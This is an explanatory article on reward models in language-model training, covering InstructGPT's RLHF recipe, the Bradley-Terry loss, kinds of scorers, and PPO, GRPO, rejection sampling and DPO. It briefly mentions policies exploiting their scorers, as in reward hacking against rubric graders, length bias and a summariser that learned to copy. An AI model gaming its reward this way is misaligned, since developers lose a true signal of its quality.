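# Reward models as training infrastructure: how they score outputs, why they are rarely shipped, and how they differ from general-purpose AI graders

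## What is a reward model, and why does training use one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. During training, the other model produces an answer, the reward model gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the other model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People who use a chatbot interact only with the model that writes the answers, although the reward model shaped much of what the chatbot does.

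The model that writes the answers is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text a user gives it is the prompt, and the text it produces is the output (many papers write "completion" or "response"). A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model with only this training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives a similar example. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might write about gravity,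 relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues text as a random web page might. Microsoft AI (2026) says that the early stages of training give its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, broad knowledge but do not specify how it should behave.

Developers can correct some of this by having the model imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning goes further. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward.

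Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A video game already keeps score, but an explanation of the Moon landing has no built-in score for clarity.

### More attempts than people can judge

People can recognise a good explanation, so in principle they could do the scoring, but training needs a very large number of scores. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a policy learned to summarise Reddit posts over 1 million training episodes, each consisting of one summary and one reward. About 80 contractors made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries for the project. If a contractor needed a minute to read a post and rate its summary, a million ratings would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work for all 80 people. That would cover only one training run, and the researchers trained several policies at different settings.

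Timing is a harder obstacle to human scoring than cost. People can't score the outputs in advance, because the outputs change as the policy learns. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 built to follow instructions, each run covered 256,000 outputs in 500 batches of 512. Each batch had to be scored before the policy could be updated and generate the next one, so training would have had to stop 500 times to wait for human scores.

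Runs have since grown far larger. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that Beam, a model released in October 2026, made more than 100 million attempts during four weeks of reinforcement learning, or about 41 a second. If people scored each attempt by hand in one minute, it would take more than 10,000 of them working full time to finish in those four weeks.

A reward model reduces the need for human judgments by learning to predict them. People judge a sample of outputs, developers train a model on those judgments, and the model scores the remaining outputs much faster than people could. OpenAI acknowledged that the reward model is "only a proxy for human preferences", since it was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of outputs.

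### The three steps of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT and the training recipe that made reward models standard. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In the first step, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also wrote most of the roughly 13,000 prompts in this training set.

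In the second step, the contractors ranked outputs instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, they ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Each ranking gave many preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt with a label marking the better one. Four ranked outputs yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. To make the reward model, OpenAI took a language model, replaced the final layer that picks the next word with one that produces a single number, and trained it to give the preferred output of each pair the higher number.

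The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted their choices with similar accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and held out the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of held-out contractors 69.6 per cent of the time. Agreement between contractors and prediction accuracy are not quite the same measure, but the results suggest that the models learned preferences the contractors shared, rather than just memorising individual tastes.

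Reinforcement learning came third, and it used no new human labels. The policy began as the imitation model from the first step. It received one of about 31,000 customer prompts and wrote an answer, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy. A penalty limited how far the policy drifted from its starting point. OpenAI trained policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three, so a reward model can be much smaller than the model it trains. OpenAI had also tried reward models of 175 billion parameters, but their training was less stable and using them took far more compute.

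Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Contractors who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result did not just reflect the tastes of the people whose judgments had trained the reward model. InstructGPT answered the request about the Moon landing with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

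The recipe produces a reward model and a policy, but users receive only the policy from the third step. Developers stop using the reward model when training ends, unless they collect fresh comparisons and repeat the process. For example, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same method. Trainers wrote conversations, and other trainers ranked alternative replies. OpenAI trained reward models on those rankings, used them to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, and released only the chatbot to the public.

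OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for paying developers, but a footnote adds that the versions on sale came from a "similar but slightly different training method" applied to the same human feedback. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* partly explains the difference. It reports that davinci-002 learned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, while its successor, davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a separate reward model. Some early customers of "InstructGPT" were therefore using a model trained without the paper's third step, and they did not receive a reward model either.

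### Where the idea came from

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that using human feedback directly as the reward is "prohibitively expensive" when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, they showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for training the policy. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a ready formula for, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

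People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour, so cutting the labour further would have brought little benefit. On the robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari was harder, and in the game Qbert the policy never got past the first level with human feedback.

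A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave the approach its name and a broader rationale in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separated learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's role, from learning how to achieve it, which is the policy's. Developers can then use a more capable policy with the same setup, and when something goes wrong, they can ask whether the problem is the learned goal or how the policy pursues it. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Where this is true, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. They presented the approach as a research direction, with no guarantee of success.

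Researchers next used reward models to train language models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt at summarisation that used 60,000 human labels and went slightly wrong. OpenAI had asked its labelers only to ensure accuracy, and they came to prefer sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained the labelers carefully and monitored whether they agreed with the researchers. They collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from length, because the labelers liked longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered a larger policy's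 score from about 70 per cent to 65. InstructGPT applied the same procedure to instructions of every kind.

### The scorers in use today

By 2026 the kind of reward model that trained InstructGPT had company. Four sorts of scorer now supply rewards:

- A scalar reward model reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, with no text. InstructGPT's was of this sort.
- A generative reward model is a language model that developers have trained to judge, and it delivers its verdict in writing, often after written reasoning.
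- A general-purpose grader is an ordinary language model with a prompt telling it to judge. It has had no training for that task. Researchers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge".
- A verifier is a program that checks an output against a known answer or a test.

The names in the list are not fully settled. Lambert puts generative reward models and LLM-as-a-judge under one heading, though only generative reward models get special training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "verifier" for a grader, a language model that judges answers against written criteria.

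Developers choose a scorer largely based on whether answers can be checked mechanically. In mathematics and programming they often can, and there, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), "a reward model is no longer needed". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, learned programming from a verifier that ran its code against test cases. Its developers used verifiers in the initial stage of training, but returned to imitation and human-preference methods in the final stages to improve the model's language. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a check for correctness leaves open whether to reward style, consistency or length as well.

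No such check exists for open-ended questions in medicine or science. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes the substitute now commonly used for them, a general-purpose grader that follows a rubric (a written list of criteria for a good answer). Most evaluation also uses this kind of grader, to measure a finished model without training it.

Training for ordinary conversation, where quality is mostly a matter of what people like, still uses reward models. Lambert describes this part of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. In *Reward Modeling*, he writes that the scalar type is the most common and is used for most preference training. Some recent recipes have moved to the generative type. For its open model *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA used a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters that reads a conversation and two candidate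 replies, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the family, explains that several studies had found generative reward models better than scalar ones at handling unfamiliar outputs, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit.

Developers also combine scorers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Omni Thinker that pairs rule-based rewards with rubric-based preferences for dialogue and writing. The survey also describes using language models as graders to label the preference pairs that a reward model learns from, a job done by 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

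## How is a reward model trained, and what does its score mean?

Preference pairs contain no scores, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every output the policy produces. To get scores from the pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive number, its strength. As Lambert sets it out, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

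P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An item three times as strong as its rival should win three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so developers let the network output a score, r, and define the strength as e^r (where e is about 2.718). Substituting this into the formula, then dividing top and bottom by A's strength, leaves only the difference between the two scores:

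P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a different starting point. It assumes that each output has a fixed quality, and that the judged difference between two outputs varies randomly from one judgment to the next, following a bell-shaped "logistic" distribution centred on the true difference. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the exact probability that A is judged better than B. This treats people who disagree as making noisy measurements of the same quality, which is a strong assumption, since people may also disagree because they want different things.

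To train the reward model, developers need a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss smaller. For one preference pair, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives one output a score of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first with a probability of about 0.82. The loss is about 0.20 if the person does, and about 1.70 if the person chooses the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.18. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the output the person didn't choose, so the unexpected choice moves them about four and a half times as much as the expected one. *From Approximation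 to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

### A language model with a single number as output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the text up to that point. A final layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers usually turn such a model into a scalar reward model by replacing that layer with a small "head", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The head multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Developers use the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only the final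 hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and output.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the new head with random weights. The network scores each output in a pair separately, and the two scores are combined only in the loss. The finished reward model can therefore score a single output on its own.

The rest of the network starts from an existing language model. In *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released models, Meta describes starting its reward models from saved versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. Meta was concerned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour invented facts. Training is usually a single pass through the comparisons, because reward models easily memorise their training data. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports that its own reward model suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance"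 on the second pass.

### A score is not a grade

Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability of 0.82 and the same loss of 0.20 as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt. One reward model could score answers to a maths question around 5 and poems around −5, and another could do the opposite with the same loss. A score of 2.0 therefore means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt. Multiplying the scores, however, changes the difference. Doubling 2.0 and 0.5 to 4.0 and 1.0 widens it from 1.5 to 3 and raises the predicted probability to 0.95.

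Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT's reward model, using answers their contractors had written. A positive score from that model meant roughly "better than the average contractor's answer". But shifting all scores by the same amount does not make them comparable across prompts.

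The score is also not the probability that the answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that anyone who needs that probability must add a separate step to convert scores into probabilities, for example to decide when an answer is safe enough to show. Lambert describes reward models as outputting the probability that a text is "of high quality", but he defines this as the probability that it is the chosen answer in a pair, which depends on the other answer.

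In practice, scores reflect an answer's absolute quality more closely than the ranking loss requires. Meta asked people to rate single answers from 1 to 7, with three reviews for each, and found that its reward models' average scores tracked the ratings. This is probably because the same weights score answers to every prompt, so a fault such as rambling lowers the score in much the same way wherever it occurs. Meta still needed an extra term in the loss when it wanted a fixed cut-off for unsafe answers. The cut-off caught 73.0 per cent of them with the ranking loss alone and 90.4 per cent with the extra term.

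Another way to put answers to different prompts on one scale would be to compare them directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows this. It also shows that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. However, people may struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

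### When no set of scores fits

Some patterns of preference can't be represented exactly by scores. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 73 per cent prefer B to C. Each figure corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A must score 2 more than C, and 88 per cent of people should prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60 per cent, no three scores can reproduce all the preferences exactly. If most people prefer C to A, the preferences form a cycle, and no three scores can even give the preferred output the higher score in every pair.

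*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the general version of this condition. Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not the condition holds. When it fails, the resulting approximation can reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought. Preferences that meet the condition can also mislead. If people short of attention habitually pick the more familiar format or the more concise answer, their choices may still be perfectly consistent. The scores then fit the habit exactly, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a judgment of quality.

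### How often people agree

People often disagree about which output is better, and this limits what a reward model can learn. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Even the researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the contractors' choices about as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

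The reward models may not have reached their maximum possible accuracy, because that maximum may be higher than the rate at which two people agree. An ideal model would always pick the majority's choice, and how often it matched a single contractor would depend on how the disagreement was spread across pairs of outputs. If every pair divided the contractors in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent would imply a split of about 84 to 16, and the ideal model would match a contractor's choice 84 per cent of the time. If the contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the ideal model would match only 72.6 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore between almost as accurate as the ideal model and 11 percentage points less accurate.

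Human raters agree on some comparisons and split on others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the same dataset. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, about a road trip across the United States, and voted unanimously on the other. To measure how much this affects reward model accuracy, Meta asked contractors to say how strongly they preferred the better answer. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models, each on its matching test set.

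| How much better the preferred answer was | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the models did little better than the 50 per cent expected from chance. Meta argues that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the chat model. But clear cases became rarer during the project, because the chat model's answers improved and contractors increasingly had to choose between two good ones. An average accuracy of 63 per cent is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the pairs were.

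Reward scores can also hide disagreement among raters. If raters split evenly between two outputs, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, just as it would be for two outputs that nobody could tell apart. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises standard reward modelling for keeping the score and discarding the variation in people's judgments. It also contrasts reward modelling with chess, where a similar method produces players' Elo ratings. Chess has far more games than players, so each rating is based on many results. Preference datasets have nearly as many outputs as comparisons, so an output's score depends mostly on what the network has learned from other outputs.

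Overall accuracy also doesn't show which features of an output affect its score. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking people to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, close to the 84.1 per cent of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. The model had learned a good deal about meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time. But it favoured longer summaries too much. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher in fewer than two-thirds of cases, while people preferred it in about 76 per cent.

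### Rankings, margins and softer labels

Ranking several outputs at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did, takes much less work than comparing every pair separately. But each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so the reward model had to process each output only once.

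Developers can also train on the whole ranking at once. Lambert describes the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the outputs, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If three outputs score 2.0, 0.5 and 0, the probability that the first is chosen as best is about 0.74, and the probability that the second then beats the third is about 0.62. The probability of that order is their product, about 0.46. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

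Ordinary preference pairs also leave out how strongly the person preferred one answer. Meta tried to capture this in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference before computing the loss. The margin was larger when the contractor had called one answer "significantly better", and zero for the closest pairs. In the earlier example, a margin of 1 would reduce the difference from 1.5 to 0.5 and raise the loss from 0.20 to 0.47, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5 to 63.0 per cent, with most of the gain on the clearest pairs. A larger margin helped slightly more on those pairs but made the model worse on the closest ones. It also drove scores towards two extremes, which Meta noted could disrupt the reinforcement learning that followed.

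Meta dropped the margin a year later because its benefit had diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For some prompts, Meta had contractors edit the better answer to improve it, which gave three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), however, found that margins improved preference modelling when applied to all the data. On pairs with strong preferences, a margin alone helped only slightly, and it worked best when combined with soft labels.

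A soft label replaces "A is better" with a probability, such as 0.9. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, but with a soft label it is lowest at a specific gap. Cohere used a label of 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which puts that gap at about 6.9, and 0.5 for trusted ties, which puts it at zero. InstructGPT's developers had discarded ties.

Developers can also skip comparisons and train a model to predict the rating a person would give a single answer. Its score then has an absolute meaning, as a point on the rating scale. NVIDIA combined the two approaches in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. Converting the same ratings into pairs and training further with a Bradley-Terry loss gave 92.9. Training on newly collected preferences instead raised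 the score to 93.7, or 93.3 in a repeat run. This small gain seems to have come from the new human judgments rather than the change of method.

### Labels from an AI

The loss doesn't depend on who made the comparison, so a language model can replace the contractors. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a large dataset built this way. An AI scored outputs from many models on aspects such as honesty, and the researchers turned the scores into preference pairs. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs, using the gap between the AI's two scores as the margin. Similarly, for the first stage of its training, Cohere used a group of existing reward models to relabel about 4 million examples. It then trained on about 350,000 higher-quality examples, some with human labels. When the group of models contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the example back to the first stage.

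AI labels are cheap and can be more consistent than human labels. Consistent labels are easier to predict, so a reward model may reach a higher accuracy on AI labels without matching human preferences any better. The model learns to predict the AI's choices, including any bias in them, and only a comparison with human judgments can show where those choices differ from what people want.

### Outcome models, process models and value functions

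Some models consist of a language model with a small head, much like a Bradley-Terry reward model, but they predict something else and give numbers partway through an output. Lambert distinguishes them by what they predict and what they learn from.

| Model | What it predicts | Where it gives a number | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | How good the whole output is, relative to others for the same prompt | After the last token | Preference pairs |
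| Outcome reward model | The probability that the final answer will be correct | At every token | Outputs marked correct or incorrect |
| Process reward model | Whether each step of the reasoning is sound | At the end of each step | Steps marked correct, neutral or incorrect |
| Value function | How much reward is still to come | At every token | The current policy's attempts and their rewards |

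Suppose a policy has to multiply 17 by 6. It writes "10 × 6 = 60", then "7 × 6 = 44", then "60 + 42 = 102". The second step is wrong, but the final answer is right. To train an outcome reward model on this solution, developers would mark every token as correct, because only the final answer counts. To train a process reward model, they would mark the second step as incorrect and the other two as correct. Labeling each step catches the error, but someone has to judge every step, whereas a program can check a final answer.

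Lambert traces outcome reward models to Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced the GSM8K set of school maths problems in 2021 and called their trained scorers "verifiers". Later authors have used the term "outcome reward model" loosely. For example, a model trained on comparisons between correct and incorrect answers is still a Bradley-Terry model. An outcome reward model doesn't need pairs, and its score, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, is an estimated probability of being correct. To score a whole answer, developers combine its token scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. They can combine the step scores of a process reward model in the same way, or use them to abandon a line of reasoning that has started badly.

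A value function predicts the future reward from a given point in an unfinished output. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy reaches the correct answer three times in ten after writing "7 × 6 = 44", the value at that point is 0.3. An outcome reward model might give a similar number, but it learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, whereas a value function learns from the policy's latest attempts, so its targets change as the policy improves. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, compares the reward model's score with the value function's prediction to determine whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. The two models are similar enough in form that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started their value functions as copies of the reward model.

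## How does the score change the model that users get?

A score changes the policy only when a training algorithm uses it to adjust the policy's weights. Developers mainly use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, to pick the policy's best outputs for fine-tuning it, to build preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), or to filter training data. Most of the recent training recipes combine several of these methods.

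### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The policy writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole output. Calculus then shows how to move each weight to make that output more likely, a direction known as the gradient. Lambert reduces the main reinforcement learning algorithms to one product:

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log P(output)

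The advantage measures how much better or worse the output scored than expected. Training then makes the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The calculation uses only the scorer's number, so that number can come from a reward model, a general-purpose grader or a verifier.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, first charges the policy for drifting from its starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and compare the probability that each model gives to the output:

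net reward = score − β × log(P under policy / P under reference)

Suppose the reward model gives an output a score of 2.0, the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the log-probability ratio is 5. The net reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A log ratio of 5 means that the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write this exact output. In an output of 500 tokens, an average rise of only 1 per cent in each token's probability produces that ratio.

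The log ratio, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which gives the KL penalty its name. Developers use the penalty because a reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from that range.

PPO then subtracts the value function's prediction from the net reward to get the advantage. If the value function predicted 1.2, a net reward of 1.5 gives an advantage of 0.3. If it predicted 2.0, the same output has an advantage of −0.5, and the update makes that output less likely despite its positive score.

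The value function makes a prediction at every token, so PPO can give different parts of an output different advantages. For example, if the predicted reward falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the policy multiplying 17 by 6 writes "7 × 6 = 44", the simplest version of the calculation gives that step an advantage of −0.5, even if the final answer is right.

The last part of PPO limits the size of each update. Generating outputs is slow, so developers commonly take between one and four update steps on each batch, and by the second step the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the outputs. PPO tracks this with a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. For each token, PPO maximises

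min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage stops receiving updates from that batch once its probability passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, it stops once its probability falls below 0.08. Clipping limits how much the policy changes on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole run.

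### GRPO compares outputs within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without a value function. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as the dominant reinforcement learning method for language models. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual formula, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

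advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four outputs receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.212, so their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the last output more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing.

Adding 10 to every reward changes the rewards to 10.2, 10.5, 10.5 and 10.8 and the mean to 10.5, but the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages are still −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the update is identical. GRPO therefore suits Bradley-Terry reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero point. With PPO, the same change would make every output look about 10 points better than expected until the value function adjusted to the new rewards.

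Other parts of the reward can make the score's zero point matter again. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, used GRPO with a penalty for long answers that applied only when the reward model's score was positive. Adding 10 to every score would have applied the penalty to more answers and so changed the training.

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. In the multiplication example, the wrong step is reinforced as strongly as the correct ones if the final answer is right. When all the rewards in a group are equal, as when the policy always or never solves the prompt, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

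Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. Chang and colleagues point out that when one output in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.75 whether it beat the others by 1.0 or by 0.1. A small difference that may be grading noise then moves the policy as much as a real solution. They trained a model to search the web using the same setup with and without the division. Scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without it and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it, and the version without it scored higher at every matched check. Lambert notes that dropping the division gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two outputs succeed, and those can be the most instructive.

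The standard version of GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, separately from the reward. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models with verifiers now omit the penalty. That may be because a verifier checks an unusual answer as reliably as a familiar one. Chang and colleagues kept a small penalty in their search training, where a language model judged the answers. The randomness of the policy's token choices (its entropy) rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and reached 0.94 with it.

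### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses scores without reinforcement learning. As Lambert describes it in *Lecture 2*, developers choose a set of prompts, have the policy write perhaps 10 to 30 outputs for each, score them all, and fine-tune the policy on the best ones. This is the same imitation training that InstructGPT received, but it uses the model's own outputs instead of human-written answers.

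Developers can keep the best output for each prompt or the best outputs overall. In Lambert's example, five prompts have four outputs each. The third prompt's two best outputs score 0.9 and 0.7, while the fifth prompt's best scores 0.6. Keeping the top five overall takes two outputs from the third prompt and none from the fifth. Lambert warns that this can favour easy prompts. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model also may not be comparable across prompts.

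Best-of-n sampling follows the same steps but omits the fine-tuning. It selects a better answer and leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

Rejection sampling is simpler than GRPO, but it discards failed outputs. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested how much this matters by training a 4-billion-parameter model both ways with the same prompts and verifier. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers, then report a count, sum or median. For rejection sampling, the untrained model generated 192 outputs per prompt, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Chaudhry chose the rejection-sampling settings from 27 trial runs but used a single existing recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain the result.

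On prompts that the model sometimes solved, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3 to 77.8 per cent, while rejection sampling left it at 66.9. GRPO also scored 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points higher than rejection sampling on two other prompt sets, where both methods used the same number of outputs. On all three sets, most of GRPO's gain over the untrained model came from hard problems, for which rejection sampling rarely gets correct outputs. In the mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct outputs.

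Three rounds of rejection sampling, with new samples drawn from the policy as it improved, recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. These results come from one artificial task and one small model, so the size of the gap may be different for conversation or larger policies.

Accuracy also depended on whether the rewards were correct. When Chaudhry replaced the verifier with random rewards, accuracy fell to 47.7 per cent, well below the untrained model's. Correct rewards mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 98.0 per cent of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO-trained versions solved between 95.7 and 96.7 per cent.

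### DPO trains on preference pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as PPO, which is to maximize the score minus a KL penalty. Under the best policy for that goal, this net reward is the same for every output to a given prompt. If one output had a higher net reward than another, making it more likely would improve the policy, and its penalty would grow until the two net rewards were equal.

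The difference between two outputs' scores must therefore equal β times the difference between their log ratios:

r(A) − r(B) = β × (log ratio of A − log ratio of B)

With β at 0.1, for example, an output that scores 0.5 more than another should have a log ratio that is higher by 5. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, so the right-hand side can replace it. The loss for a preference pair becomes

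loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−β(log ratio of preferred − log ratio of rejected))]

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls β times the log ratio an implicit reward.

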